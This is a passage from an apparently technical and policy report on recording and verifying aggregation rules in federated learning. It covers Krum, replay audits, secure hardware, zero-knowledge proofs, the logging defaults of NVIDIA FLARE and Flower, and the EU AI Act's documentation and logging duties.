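| Values carried between rounds | None |
| Fallback | If fewer than seven updates arrive or the program fails, keep the previous model and log the event. Not used in round 12. |
| Code | Server release 3.1, with a hash of its source files; 64-bit numbers |
| Random seed | None needed, since every client takes part and the rule is not random |
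| Rounds covered | 1 to 100 |
| Clients in round 12 | Admitted: A, B, C, D and E, with a weight of one fifth each. Excluded: F and G. |
| Hashes for round 12 | One for each of the seven updates and one for the new model |
| Reason | The operator expects at most two compromised clients and is mainly worried about large errors. |
| Test results | Two attackers sending 10: 1.18, against 3.7 for plain averaging. Two attackers sending 0.7: 0.86, against 1.04. No attackers, with F and G sending 1.0 and 1.1: 1.08, against 1.14. |

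An auditor can check by hand that seven clients meet the condition n ≥ 2f + 3. Given the seven updates, the auditor can also repeat the calculation, confirm that it excludes F and G, and compare the result with 1.18.

The test results give the auditor grounds to question the choice. Multi-Krum did much better than averaging against large false values, but worse against subtle ones and slightly worse without an attack. The choice is reasonable if large errors are the main danger, but the operator has tested too little if the federation fears a capable attacker. The record also shows that a single missing update stops the round.

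### Keeping the updates as well

An auditor cannot establish from the fields alone that the server followed the rule. To repeat a calculation, the auditor needs the updates that went into it, and nobody can recover those from their hashes.

*ORDERS* (2026), a study of personalised federated learning, includes an audit of its own archive, which contains 8,000 records of training rounds and passes 9,438 file checks. The audit recalculated the reported results from 973,275 saved predictions, and they matched. However, the archive leaves out 860 model files totalling 3.3 gigabytes, so nobody can use it to run the models again. According to *ORDERS*, matching hashes show that the records are internally consistent but do not independently prove the experiment's outcome.

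A small federation can store every update with little difficulty. An update with a million 32-bit parameters takes up 4 megabytes, so ten hospitals training for 100 rounds produce 4 gigabytes. Google's older keyboard system used 6,500 phones a round over 3,000 rounds, which would produce 78 terabytes at the same model size.

Privacy is a bigger problem, because updates can reveal information about the data behind them. An operator who keeps every update for an auditor creates a store of sensitive material that federated learning normally avoids. Under secure aggregation, the server never has the individual updates to keep. A cryptographic proof that the server calculated correctly can sometimes replace the stored updates.

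### FactSheets for federated learning

The fields above resemble an existing design for accountability. *Towards an Accountable and Reproducible Federated Learning* (Baracaldo, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) adapts FactSheets, in which the supplier of an AI service declares how it built and tested the service. A FactSheet for one company's model can rely on that company's records, but a federation has many participants who may not trust each other, so in this design each participant signs its own claims.

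A project owner, such as the leader of a consortium, specifies the model, the aggregation rule and the settings, and lists the checks that the system should perform. An internal or external auditor later examines the results. The participants sign these claims along the way:

| Stage | Who signs | What they claim |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | project owner's system, server and every client | the specification that each of them used |
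| Data preparation | each client | a hash of its data, their origin and the preparation steps |
| Each round | server | the model it sent to each client, which clients replied and all the updates it used |
| Each round | each client | the model it received, its training settings and the update it sent |
| After training | server | any later change, such as added noise |

The system stores the claims in a tamper-evident ledger and compares them automatically. The check fails if the server claims to have sent one model and a client claims to have received another, or if the update the server used differs from the one the client sent. The finished FactSheet shows a green tick beside each verified claim and lets an auditor open the evidence.

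A signature proves who made a claim, but not that it is true. A server could report all the clients' updates correctly and still combine them with the wrong rule. The auditor has to repeat the aggregation to detect this, which is possible because the design keeps every update. Keeping them creates a conflict between privacy and transparency that Baracaldo and colleagues leave for future work.

Several German cities wanted to sort residents' ideas into categories so that each idea would reach the right office faster. The texts could contain private information, and the cities had no legal basis for sharing them, so a prototype built for the cities trained a shared model instead.

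The published log entries from this prototype include the rule's name ("KrumFusionHandler"), the number of clients (five), the number of rounds (ten), the time limit (600 seconds) and the number of the update that the server selected in round 5, but not f. With five clients, each Krum score covers three neighbours if f = 0, two if f = 1 and one if f = 2, and only the first two settings meet Krum's original condition. An auditor could not tell from these entries whether the server selected the right update. If one client missed the time limit, only four updates would remain, which is too few for Krum's guarantee even with f = 1.

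The omission is easy to fix because the specification has a place for the rule's settings. Another entry in the same table lists a misspelled "KrumFusionHandler" as the data-handling program, although a different program appears in the evidence beside it. Software could catch both mistakes by rejecting entries with missing settings or unknown names.

The framework mainly shows whether the participants declared a rule and followed it. It also stores accuracy measurements, which help in judging the choice of rule, but its automatic checks compare what happened with the project owner's specification. If the owner specified an unsuitable rule, every check could still pass.

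### What NVIDIA FLARE and Flower keep by default

NVIDIA FLARE, a framework for federated learning among institutions, automatically saves a useful part of the record. According to NVIDIA's documentation for version 2.7.0, each training job has a folder containing the server's configuration file and a log. When the job ends, FLARE moves the folder to permanent job storage, and an administrator can download it. Anyone who downloads it before the job ends gets an empty folder.

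The configuration file can identify both the rule and its weights. An example in NVIDIA's *FL server configuration file*, which documents an older product called Clara Train, names the aggregation program and gives three clients the weights 1, 1.5 and 0.8. The record should also state what the weights are based on. In Clara Train 4.1, NVIDIA's built-in rule weighted clients by the number of training steps they ran in the round, so a client could double its weight by training twice as long on the same data. The default in NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.np.recipes.fedavg* (2025) is to weight clients by the number of training examples.

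FLARE also has a separate audit log. According to NVIDIA's *Auditing*, which covers version 2.6, the log records user commands and important job events, with fields for the time, user, action and job. It can link an event on the server to the matching event on a client, which helps an auditor reconstruct who did what. The log has no field for the aggregation rule, so the auditor has to find the rule in the job's configuration.

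To save memory, FLARE's default averaging adds each client's update to a running total as it arrives and does not keep the individual updates. An auditor therefore cannot repeat the average from what the server keeps in memory. Even an auditor with copies of the updates could get different last digits by adding them in a different order, because computers round sums, and the hash of the resulting model would then no longer match. The record needs either the order of arrival or an agreed tolerance for such differences. A server that runs Krum needs a custom aggregation program, whose author decides what to keep.

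These details may differ in newer releases. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* mentions stronger monitoring features, so operators should check the defaults of the version they install.

According to *Persist the State of the SuperLink*, Flower's central server program holds its state in memory by default, and an operator who wants to keep it must name a database file. For local runs, however, Flower saves the state and log until someone deletes them. Since version 1.29, the saved state has included the application's code bundle. That change made some older runs unrecoverable after an upgrade unless the operator moved their files by hand.

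Flower's audit log has no field for the aggregation rule or its settings. According to *Configure Audit Logging*, the log records the time, the user or client, the action, the run, a hash of the application and whether the action succeeded. An auditor can use the hash to find the rule if someone kept the matching code. In one published example, in which a client collects a message from the server, the run and application hash fields are both empty. The log is available only in Flower's paid Enterprise edition, and operators have to switch it on.

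The ordinary program log contains some of the missing information. Flower's Multi-Krum logs f and m when training starts. Its Bulyan implementation, shown in *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.bulyan*, logs f and the name of the function that selects updates. Operators can replace that function with their own, and if the replacement has the same name, the log entry will look identical.

Flower also does not save models on the server automatically, according to its version 1.18 guide, *Save and Load Model Checkpoints*. Operators can extend the aggregation code to save them. Flower's Multi-Krum already selects which updates to keep but does not log their senders, so operators can add the list of selected clients in the same way.

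## Checking that the recorded rule is the one that ran

An auditor who has the rule record still needs evidence that the server used the recorded rule. The table lists the main ways to get that evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What it can establish | What the auditor must trust | Who sees individual updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's signed log | what the server says happened | the server | the server |
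| Log on a blockchain | which client sent which update, with no later changes | the clients' signing keys and most of the blockchain's operators | the server |
| Replay | that the recorded rule turns the recorded updates into the recorded model | the clients' signing keys | the server and the auditor |
| Trusted hardware | which program processed the updates | the chip's manufacturer | only the program |
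| Zero-knowledge proof | that the server calculated correctly | the cryptography | the server, in the most complete protocol so far |

### Signed logs and blockchains

A server can sign a false log and, if nobody else has a copy, replace it later. A blockchain makes replacement harder because several parties hold copies of the ledger and none can rewrite it alone.

*RollupFL* (Chowdhury, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain log with one on a blockchain. In both, each entry holds the client's identity, the round, the time and a hash of the update. The plain log also stores the update itself. In the blockchain version, the client signs its update with a private key, and the ledger stores the hash and the signature but not the update. After each round, the system combines the previous round's hash, a hash of the new entries and a hash of the new model into one value, so altering an old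 entry breaks the chain from that round onwards.

Researchers trained a small network on MNIST for 20 rounds, with 20 of 50 clients taking part in each. A round took 44 to 47 milliseconds without a log, 50 with a plain log and 134 to 137 with a blockchain. Over 100 rounds, the blockchain would add about nine seconds, which would hardly matter to a hospital federation. The ledger also stays small, because a hash and a signature take up about 96 bytes. A system the size of Google's older keyboard system would produce about 2 gigabytes of hashes and signatures, compared with 78 terabytes of updates.

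Chowdhury and colleagues report that, with 30% of clients Byzantine, an audit identified 65% of the attackers from the plain log and 95% from the blockchain. The tamper detection rates were 58% and 92%. These figures are hard to interpret. Both logs record the sender of every update, and a signature proves who sent an update but not whether it was hostile. To recognise an attack, the auditor has to examine the update itself, which only the plain log keeps. The tamper detection rate also counts detected malicious updates, although a malicious client's update can be correctly signed and unaltered.

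Neither log has a field for the aggregation rule. In the running example, the chain would hold hashes of the seven updates and of the new model. The chain would pass every check whether the server had used Multi-Krum, which moves the model by 1.18, or the plain average, which moves it by 3.7.

A small federation can get much of the benefit without a blockchain. If ten hospitals sign their updates and each keeps the latest hash in the chain, the server cannot rewrite an earlier round without conflicting with the hashes all ten have saved. Each hospital can also check for its own entry, and a missing entry suggests that the server dropped its update.

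### Replaying rounds

In a replay, an auditor repeats the server's calculation.

1. The auditor obtains the stored updates and checks them against the clients' signatures.
2. The auditor runs the recorded code with the recorded settings, random seed and any values carried over from the previous round.
3. The auditor compares the result with the model that the clients received.

This works for any rule, including Krum and the median, but only with the signatures. Without them, a dishonest server could choose a model and then invent seven updates that produce it. The auditor also needs a membership list that the server does not control, because otherwise the server could enrol fake clients and sign for them.

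An auditor can save work by replaying only a random sample of rounds, if the server has to store every round and cannot predict the sample. Suppose the server broke the rule in 10 of 100 rounds. A random sample of 20 rounds has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If the server broke the rule only once, the chance is 20%. The auditor should always replay the last round, because no later training can undo a change made there.

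A replay cannot detect a server that shows the honest updates to an allied client before that client signs its own, because the server has still followed the rule. However, Krum's proof assumes that attackers know everyone else's updates, so its guarantee still holds if at most f clients are Byzantine.

The main cost is privacy. Where the clients accept that an auditor sees their stored updates, replay is the simplest strong check.

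### Trusted hardware and Google's system

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program in memory the machine's owner cannot read or change. The chip signs a hash of the program it has loaded, a step called remote attestation. Each client compares this hash with the published program's hash and, if they match, encrypts its update so that only that program can read it.

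A program running on secure hardware can apply any aggregation rule and needs far less extra computation than a cryptographic proof. SEAR, a 2021 system mentioned by Lesaignoux and colleagues, uses such hardware to combine private updates with a robust rule. But clients must trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips, for example by observing how programs access memory.

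The hash may not cover the program's settings. If the operator supplies Krum's f when the program starts, the hash is the same for every value of f, so the signed statement has to include the settings. The operator also controls the network connection and can withhold some clients' encrypted updates, so clients still need a way to confirm that theirs arrived.

Google uses this approach in its confidential federated computations system, which Daly and colleagues described in 2026. Google publishes the permitted programs in a public log, so an outsider can read how a program combines people's contributions, as long as the rule and its settings are in the published material and not supplied later. If the log lists several permitted programs, the outsider also needs to know which one produced a particular model.

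In Google's design, the server hardware does the training, so a hostile phone can falsify its data but cannot write its own update. This is closer to the weaker threat under which Peng and colleagues found that the plain average can outperform robust rules. Being able to read the aggregation rule may therefore matter more in this system than using a robust one.

### Why Krum and medians are hard to check privately

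Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates, which is enough to compute an average but not to apply most robust rules. In the running example, the sum is 25.9 and the median is 1.2, but seven updates of 3.7 would have the same sum and a median of 3.7. Neither the server nor an auditor can find the median or an update's nearest neighbours from the sum alone.

Krum also exposes a client's update in a way that encryption cannot prevent. It outputs one client's update, so anyone who sees the model before and after the round can work out that update exactly. Multi-Krum hides individual updates better by averaging several.

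A zero-knowledge proof could in principle cover either rule without revealing its inputs to the auditor. To build one, the server has to express its calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers. Comparisons take a lot of computation in this form, as Lesaignoux and colleagues explain. An ordinary program can stop at the first digit that differs, but a proof has to work through every digit, since stopping early would reveal something about the numbers. Proofs about floating-point numbers, the usual format for model parameters, are also very slow.

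With 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, Krum compares 4,950 pairs of updates, which requires 495 million squared differences. A proof of the median needs 10 million comparisons, one for each client and parameter, even if it only counts how many values lie on each side of the announced result. Comparing each client's update with a single reference takes only 10 million multiplications in total, plus one final decision per client.

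Sums are much easier because some commitments can be added together. The Pedersen commitment to a value u is

c = u·G + o·H,

where G and H are public elements of a mathematical group and o is a random number. The random number hides u, and the client cannot later find a different value that fits c. Adding the commitments to u₁ and u₂ gives a commitment to u₁ + u₂. An auditor can therefore check an announced sum without seeing the numbers behind it.

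### A rule fixed five rounds ahead

*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (Onobhayedo and Oamen, 2025) proposes a design that relies on such sums. A committee replaces the single server and records each round on a blockchain. A policy file names the aggregation rule, which can be the trimmed mean, the median or neither. By default, the committee uses a weighted sum unless the updates vary unusually widely, in which case it applies a trimmed mean that removes 20% at each end.

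Any new policy must wait at least five rounds before it takes effect. At two hours per round, this gives participants at least ten hours to object or leave. Each round's receipt is supposed to identify the policy in force, so that the committee cannot choose a rule after seeing the updates and claim it had planned to use it all along. This part of the design is useful and needs little technology. A group of hospitals could achieve the same by signing the policy before training starts.

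The design is also meant to prove that the committee applied the policy, but the evidence that it does so is much weaker. Each committee member signs a commitment to its own partial sum, and the auditor checks that these add up to the committed total. The relevant theorem covers only a weighted sum of the signed partial sums, not the sorting and trimming that make a trimmed mean robust.

A trimmed mean is computed from the sum of selected values, and the check does not show that the committee selected the right ones. In the running example with f = 2, the correct values are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.8, which average 1.37. A committee that wanted a lower result could keep 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 0.97. Both selections have valid sums, and both receipts could carry the label "trimmed mean". To verify the rule itself, the auditor compares the method named for the round with the method in the policy,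 which establishes only that the two labels match.

The appendix raises doubts about even that comparison, because its receipt format has no fields for the aggregation rule, the policy version, whether the committee used trimming, or the commitment to the combined update. It does have fields for payments, the number of participants and the encoding of numbers. According to the main text, receipts contain some of the missing information, so the appendix may be incomplete. But a programmer who followed it would produce receipts with no information about the rule.

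Two parts of the design also conflict, because secure aggregation hides individual updates from the committee, but the committee has to sort individual values to calculate a trimmed mean or median. Onobhayedo and Oamen do not explain how the committee could sort values that are hidden from it.

They describe their work as a design, "not an actual implementation". One appendix refers to measurements from a prototype, but according to the cost analysis, its figures come from calculations and published benchmarks. By these figures, proofs would be 10 to 100 kilobytes, and an auditor could check them in about ten seconds. The estimated cost of a round with 10,000 participants ranges from a tenth of a cent to about five dollars.

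### Proving a simpler rule

Lesaignoux and colleagues went further in September 2026 with a protocol that proves both which updates the server should exclude and the final sum. To do this, they replaced Krum and the median with a rule that is easier to prove. The server compares each update's direction with the group's overall direction, rejects updates that differ too much and averages the rest.

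1. **Commitments.** Each client divides its update by its length, so that the scaled update has length 1. It publishes a commitment to every parameter of the scaled update and another to the original length. It signs these together with the round number, and sends the actual values to the server.
2. **Similarity scores.** The server adds up the scaled updates to form a reference. It calculates the cosine similarity between each client's update and this reference, and proves that the products behind the scores match the clients' commitments.
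3. **Exclusion.** The server compares each score with a public threshold. It commits to a 1 for every client it accepts and a 0 for every client it rejects, and proves that each hidden digit follows from the score.
4. **Weighted sum.** The server multiplies each scaled update by its hidden digit and its original length, adds up the results and divides by the number of accepted clients. It proves that the sum and the rounding are correct without revealing that number.

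The clients post their commitments on a public board that nobody can edit. Anyone can then check that the proofs cover every signed submission that arrived before the deadline, so the server cannot leave one out undetected.

The exclusion test avoids square roots, which are expensive to prove. If s is the reference, v is a scaled update and T is the threshold, the server proves whether

⟨s, v⟩² ≥ T² · ‖s‖² and ⟨s, v⟩ ≥ 0.

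The second condition is necessary because squaring removes the sign, so an update in exactly the opposite direction would otherwise pass.

The proofs hide the list of excluded clients from everyone except the server. This keeps attackers from learning whether they were excluded, but it conflicts with a rule record that names the clients excluded in each round. An honest hospital could be excluded from every round without finding out. Lesaignoux and colleagues note that revealing the exclusions would also make the proofs simpler.

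### What the simpler rule gives up

The similarity test compares only the directions of updates. In the running example, all seven updates are positive numbers, so each has a similarity of 1 and the rule returns 3.7, the same as the plain average. A single parameter is an unfair test of a rule about directions, but the rule has the same weakness with two. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.5), and an attacker sends (1,000, 0). All four have a similarity above 0.9, so the server accepts them all and returns about (251, 0.13).

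This happens because the last step restores the original lengths. The protocol limits these lengths only to the range of numbers its arithmetic can handle. None of the six tested attacks combined an acceptable direction with an extreme length. An operator should therefore add a maximum length, which would require only one extra comparison per client.

The threshold can also exclude honest clients. In their timing tests, Lesaignoux and colleagues used 0.903, which accepts updates within about 25 degrees of the reference. Complete models that started from the same point are often that close, but updates from clients with different data may not be. If three hospitals send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each has a similarity of 0.58 to the reference and the server rejects all three. An optional version uses the average score as the threshold, which could exclude up to half of the clients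 when nobody attacks.

They tested the fixed-threshold rule on handwriting (FEMNIST), tweets (Sentiment140) and artificial data, with 10% to 40% of clients malicious. The table shows each rule's average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, compared with plain averaging when nobody attacked.

| Rule | Handwriting | Tweets | Artificial data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable rule | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
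| Coordinate-wise median | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Krum | 3.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| FLAegis | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

FLAegis, the group's earlier rule, is impractical to prove. The provable rule did slightly better than the median on average, but only because of the handwriting results. Its worst losses were also much larger than its average loss. On the artificial data, accuracy fell from 92% to about 80% when 40% of clients pushed the model in the opposite direction. The results do not show how the provable rule performs without attackers, so an operator cannot tell how much accuracy it loses in ordinary rounds.

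### What the proofs cost

The next table gives estimated times per round on a large cloud server. The last column includes the time to check that clients scaled their updates correctly. The protocol needs this check if the server might collude with a client, since the server could otherwise accept an update that is too long.

| Clients | Parameters | Creating the proofs | Checking them | Checking them and the clients' scaling |
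|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 108 s | 9 s | 26 s |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 147 s | 86 s | 254 s |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 359 s | 84 s | 252 s |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s | 2,524 s |

Lesaignoux and colleagues calculated these times from the number of cryptographic operations. In their prototype, the time for the main proofs grew in proportion to both the number of clients and the number of parameters. The 147-second estimate therefore looks too low, because it is only 36% higher than the estimate for a tenth as many parameters.

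For 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, creating the proofs for 100 rounds would take three hours, which is acceptable for hospitals that spend months collecting scans. At the largest size in the table, creating the proofs would take about 50 hours, and a full check would take another 70 hours.

The protocol also needs hundreds of megabytes of storage at the sizes evaluated. Much of this is unavoidable because each parameter needs its own commitment of about 30 bytes, compared with 4 bytes for the parameter itself. The commitments from 100 clients with 100,000 parameters each take about 300 megabytes per round. With 1,000 clients and a million parameters each, they take about 30 gigabytes.

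The server still sees every update, so the protocol suits a federation whose members trust the server to keep their updates confidential but want proof that it combined them correctly. Members who also want to hide their updates from the server need a different design.

### Running Krum on encrypted updates

PRoVeFL, which Kasyap and colleagues published in July 2026, keeps the original aggregation rules and hides the updates from the servers. It needs at least two servers, at least one of them honest.

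1. The servers create a shared encryption key, and can decrypt something only if all of them cooperate. They also generate an encrypted random number r that none of them knows.
2. Each client multiplies its encrypted update by r, splits the result into parts and sends one part to each server. It also publishes a commitment to every parameter.
3. For every pair of clients, the servers calculate the squared differences while the updates are still encrypted. They then decrypt the results together and see the true values multiplied by r².
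4. Each server checks the others' results against the clients' commitments, and stops the round if any do not match.
5. The servers add up the distances and select the update with the lowest Krum score.

The multiplication hides the true distances without changing their order. If r were 10, the five honest scores in the running example would change from 0.29, 0.09, 0.11, 0.21 and 1.49 to 29, 9, 11, 21 and 149, and the rule would still select the second client.

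The trimmed mean works similarly. The servers decrypt masked differences between clients' values, and the sign of each difference shows which value is larger. For FLTrust, they compare the encrypted updates with the server's own update. In tests on CIFAR-10, all three rules were about as accurate on encrypted updates as on ordinary ones.

A client that colludes with a server could use its own update to work out r and unmask the other clients' updates. Kasyap and colleagues counter this by adding a small random offset to each masked result. However, their equations for checking the results do not include the offsets, so it is unclear how a server can use the offsets and the checks together.

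The published commitments are a more serious concern because, unlike Pedersen commitments, they contain no random number. A parameter stored with 24-bit precision has only about 17 million possible values, so anyone could recover each parameter by trying values until one matched its commitment. The privacy proof relies on a problem that is hard only when the hidden number comes from a vastly larger range. A federation should not use this version for sensitive updates until its designers fix the commitments.

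The cost depends heavily on the rule. The table shows the data exchanged, in gigabytes, with two servers and 100,000 parameters.

| Clients | Krum | Trimmed mean | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 13.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

Krum's figure for 200 clients is probably too low, because doubling the number of clients from 100 quadruples the number of pairs. The reported speed advantages of 10 and 100 times over two earlier systems, ELSA and Prio, come from tests of a simple limit on the size of each update, so they do not apply to Krum.

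Checking Krum's distances may take more computation than the published analysis suggests, because the protocol repeats the check for every pair of clients. Kasyap and colleagues count one pairing, a slow cryptographic operation, for each parameter and conclude that the work does not depend on the number of clients. With 100,000 parameters, checking every pair of clients takes 4.5 million pairings for ten clients and 495 million for 100.

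A client that receives the new model must also trust the server to have done the checks and the final selection honestly, whereas anyone can verify the proofs of Lesaignoux and colleagues. For ten hospitals that want to use Krum or Multi-Krum, it is still more practical to have an auditor they all trust replay the aggregation, because replay checks the whole rule and needs only signatures and a few gigabytes of storage.

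## Whether recording the rule should be required

An auditor can replay a round only if the operator recorded the rule and kept the updates, and neither FLARE nor Flower does both by default. A law or a contract between the participants could require a record. There is a strong case for requiring a dated statement of the rule, its settings and the clients it excluded. The case for requiring a public cryptographic proof is weaker, because a proof takes more computation and limits the choice of rule.

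### The case for a duty

The aggregation rule determines whose data influence the model. In Malkani's heart-disease federation, the Swiss hospital had no influence under the weighted median. A hospital that joins such a federation spends staff time and accepts some privacy risk, so it has good reason to ask beforehand how the server could discount its contribution.

An operator can also change the rule without telling anyone, or misreport it afterwards. Onobhayedo and Oamen describe an operator who relaxes a fairness threshold after seeing that a model is biased, and another who adopts a policy in round 100 and applies it to rounds 95 to 99. An operator could do the same with the aggregation rule. Suppose the server in the running example used Krum, which returned 1.0, and the client that sent 1.8 later complains that its data had no effect. The operator could claim that the rule was Multi-Krum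 with m = 5, which would have included 1.8. The client has not seen the other updates, so it cannot disprove this. A statement signed before the first round would at least establish which rule the server should have used.

Failures are also hard to explain without a record. Suppose a model misses tumours in one hospital's scans. If the rule rejected that hospital's updates, the federation needs a different rule. If the rule admitted poisoned updates, the federation needs to find the attacker. The scans may simply be difficult, in which case changing the rule would achieve nothing. A list of the clients excluded in each round would quickly show whether the rule rejected the hospital's updates, and stored updates would help the federation check for poisoning.

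The main reason to require operators to record the aggregation rule, rather than just recommend it, is that operators with something to hide are the least likely to keep a record voluntarily.

### Objections and replies

Publishing the rule can weaken some defences, because attackers then know what they have to get past. FLDetector missed every attacker in one test of an attack that Khan and colleagues designed against it. But a rule that works only while it stays secret is a poor choice, because a single employee or former member can reveal it. Keeping the rule's name secret also adds little protection, since Krum's proof and a good trial both allow for attackers who know the rule.

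The case for hiding the server's decisions during training is stronger. Lesaignoux and colleagues hide which updates pass their similarity test because attackers could use that feedback to craft updates close to the limit. An attacker that knew its update had passed could turn it a little further each round until the server rejected it, to find out how much bias it could add.

The operator could release these decisions after training, when attackers can no longer use them in that run. But the rule might then exclude an honest hospital from 100 rounds before the hospital found out. An auditor who sees the decisions immediately could report the problem sooner.

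Random seeds need similar treatment. If attackers know how bucketing will shuffle the clients, they can plan which buckets to contaminate. The operator can publish a hash of a long random seed before the updates arrive and the seed itself afterwards. The hash keeps the operator from changing the seed later without letting attackers predict the shuffle.

Records of exclusions can also expose clients. People may conclude that an excluded hospital was hacked or keeps poor data, even if it only treats unusual patients. Removing names does not help much in a small federation. If the record shows that the server excluded an update from one of four hospitals, and three know that it accepted theirs, together they can identify the fourth.

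The stored updates are sensitive too. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns operators in a paper on federated learning (European Union, 2025) not to assume that updates are anonymous. It recommends assessing case by case whether someone could extract information about individuals from them.

Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest signatures that prove a client belongs to the federation without identifying it. A variant reveals when the same client signs twice in one round but does not link its signatures across rounds. This protects identities, but outsiders could not tell if the server had excluded the same hospital 100 times, which is the kind of unfairness a record should reveal. A better compromise for hospitals is to give each one its own history and let only the auditor see all the histories.

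Small consortia may object to the cost, but most of it comes from proofs and auditors' fees, since a statement of the rule fits on a page and software can fill in the settings, code version and excluded clients. Someone still has to test the rule and write down the reasons for choosing it, but a careful operator would do that anyway.

A more serious objection is that the record may become a formality. An operator could record a bad rule, such as Krum with f = 0, and follow it exactly, and the record could then give participants too much confidence.

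A recording requirement can reduce this problem if the record must include the reason for the choice, the results of attack tests and each client's accuracy compared with plain averaging. An auditor can reject some choices, such as Krum with only four hospitals, by simple arithmetic. It is harder to decide whether protection against a possible attack is worth a 13-point loss of accuracy. The participants have to make that judgement themselves, using the figures in the record.

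Rules that change during training are harder to record because they have no single name. The learned weights of Parsa and colleagues are still fairly easy to record, because their formula stays the same and the server can store its settings and each round's weights. In *FedReason*, however, a language model rewrites the aggregation program itself. The operator can save every version and the round in which it took effect. An auditor could then reproduce what each program did, but might not be able to tell why the language model wrote it.

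Such rules also conflict with a duty to announce changes in advance. Onobhayedo and Oamen propose a delay of at least five rounds, rising to 20 for safety-related changes as the system matures. With a five-round delay, the error that the language model corrected at round 21 would have stayed in the program until round 26. Their design allows an emergency halt of up to 72 hours, with a logged reason, but the halt would not use up any of the delay because no rounds pass while training is stopped. Measuring the delay in hours would avoid this problem, as would approving error corrections in advance.

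### How much to disclose, and to whom

The table compares four levels of disclosure.

| Option | Concerns it meets | Concerns that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Internal record | The operator can investigate failures cheaply, and attackers learn nothing. | The operator can alter the record or refuse to show it. |
| Disclosure to participants | Clients know how the server could exclude them and can object to changes. | A hostile client can read it too, and honest clients cannot check that the server followed it. |
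| Disclosure to an auditor | Someone independent can check the calculation and the exclusions while the details stay confidential. | The auditor charges fees and may see sensitive updates. |
| Public proof | Anyone can check the calculation without seeing the updates. | Proofs are expensive, suit few rules and do not show that the rule was a sensible choice. |

A hospital federation can combine the first three. Before training, all the hospitals sign a statement of the rule, its settings and the weighting method, and each keeps a copy so the operator cannot change it later without their noticing. An auditor sees the full record during training, and each hospital receives its own history of exclusions afterwards. If the operator considers some of the code a trade secret, it can show that part only to the auditor.

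Phone owners, by contrast, cannot negotiate with the operator, and few would read a list of settings. A public statement of the rule would still let researchers and journalists examine it, and secure hardware could show which program ran.

A public proof makes the most sense when participants cannot agree on an auditor, as might happen among competing banks. Requiring one from every federation could reduce security. For example, the provable rule of Lesaignoux and colleagues accepts an enormous update if it points in the right direction.

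### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its detailed duties on documentation, logging and security apply to systems that it classifies as high-risk. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. The system can be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by EU laws on goods such as medical devices and machinery (Annex I). It can also pose a significant risk in a listed area such as education, employment or law enforcement (Annex III).

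A tumour detector that several hospitals train together could therefore be high-risk, as could a model that banks use to judge whether people are creditworthy, but a phone keyboard that suggests the next word almost certainly is not. So the Act leaves out many of the federations whose participants have the least power to demand a record.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, but an amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes a heavier burden than expected to late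 technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

It also lets all small and medium-sized enterprises set up a quality management system in a simpler way, an option previously open only to the smallest firms. A start-up that coordinates a federation could benefit, but a large hospital would not.

### Documentation of design choices

Article 11 requires technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its minimum contents. Several entries are broad enough to cover federated learning and aggregation rules, although the list mentions neither.

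| Entry in Annex IV | What a federation could record there |
|---|---|
| Methods and steps of development | The training process and the aggregation rule |
| Key design choices, with reasons and assumptions | Why the operator chose the rule, and the largest number of Byzantine clients it expects |
| Decisions about trade-offs | How much accuracy the operator gave up for protection |
| Testing procedures, with dated and signed reports | Trials with and without attackers |
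| Cybersecurity measures | The rule as a defence against hostile updates |
| Accuracy for specific groups | Results for patients of hospitals that lose influence |
| Changes during the system's life | Any change of rule or settings |

The choice between Krum and plain averaging can change accuracy by many points, so a provider could hardly leave it out of the key design choices. The European Commission's *Recital 71* supports this reading because it includes algorithms and training processes in the documentation. A recital explains the purpose of a law and is not strictly binding, although Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's highest court gives recitals considerable weight.

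The required level of detail is less certain. A provider might write only "robust federated aggregation", without giving f, the weighting or the fallback. The annex has no entry for the clients excluded in each round, and it does not require the provider to keep updates for a replay. It mentions outlier detection, but as an example of data cleaning, which means removing bad records from a dataset, whereas Krum rejects a client's whole update.

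The documentation is meant to show that a system complies with the Act, so it is closer to disclosure to an auditor than to participants. A hospital that wants to see it should secure that right by contract.

### Whether the logging duty reaches training

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". The logs should help to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article does not mention training or aggregation, so it does not explicitly require a record of the aggregation rule.

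The answer depends partly on the word "lifetime", which the Act does not define. Nolte and colleagues explain that it could mean the same as "lifecycle" in Article 15, which would include design and development, or only the period in which people use the system. They add that under Article 2(8), providers do not have to meet the requirements of Article 15 during development unless they test the system in real-world conditions. Recital 71 also treats logs separately from the documentation of training. Article 12 therefore probably does not require a log of the rounds that produced the first released model.

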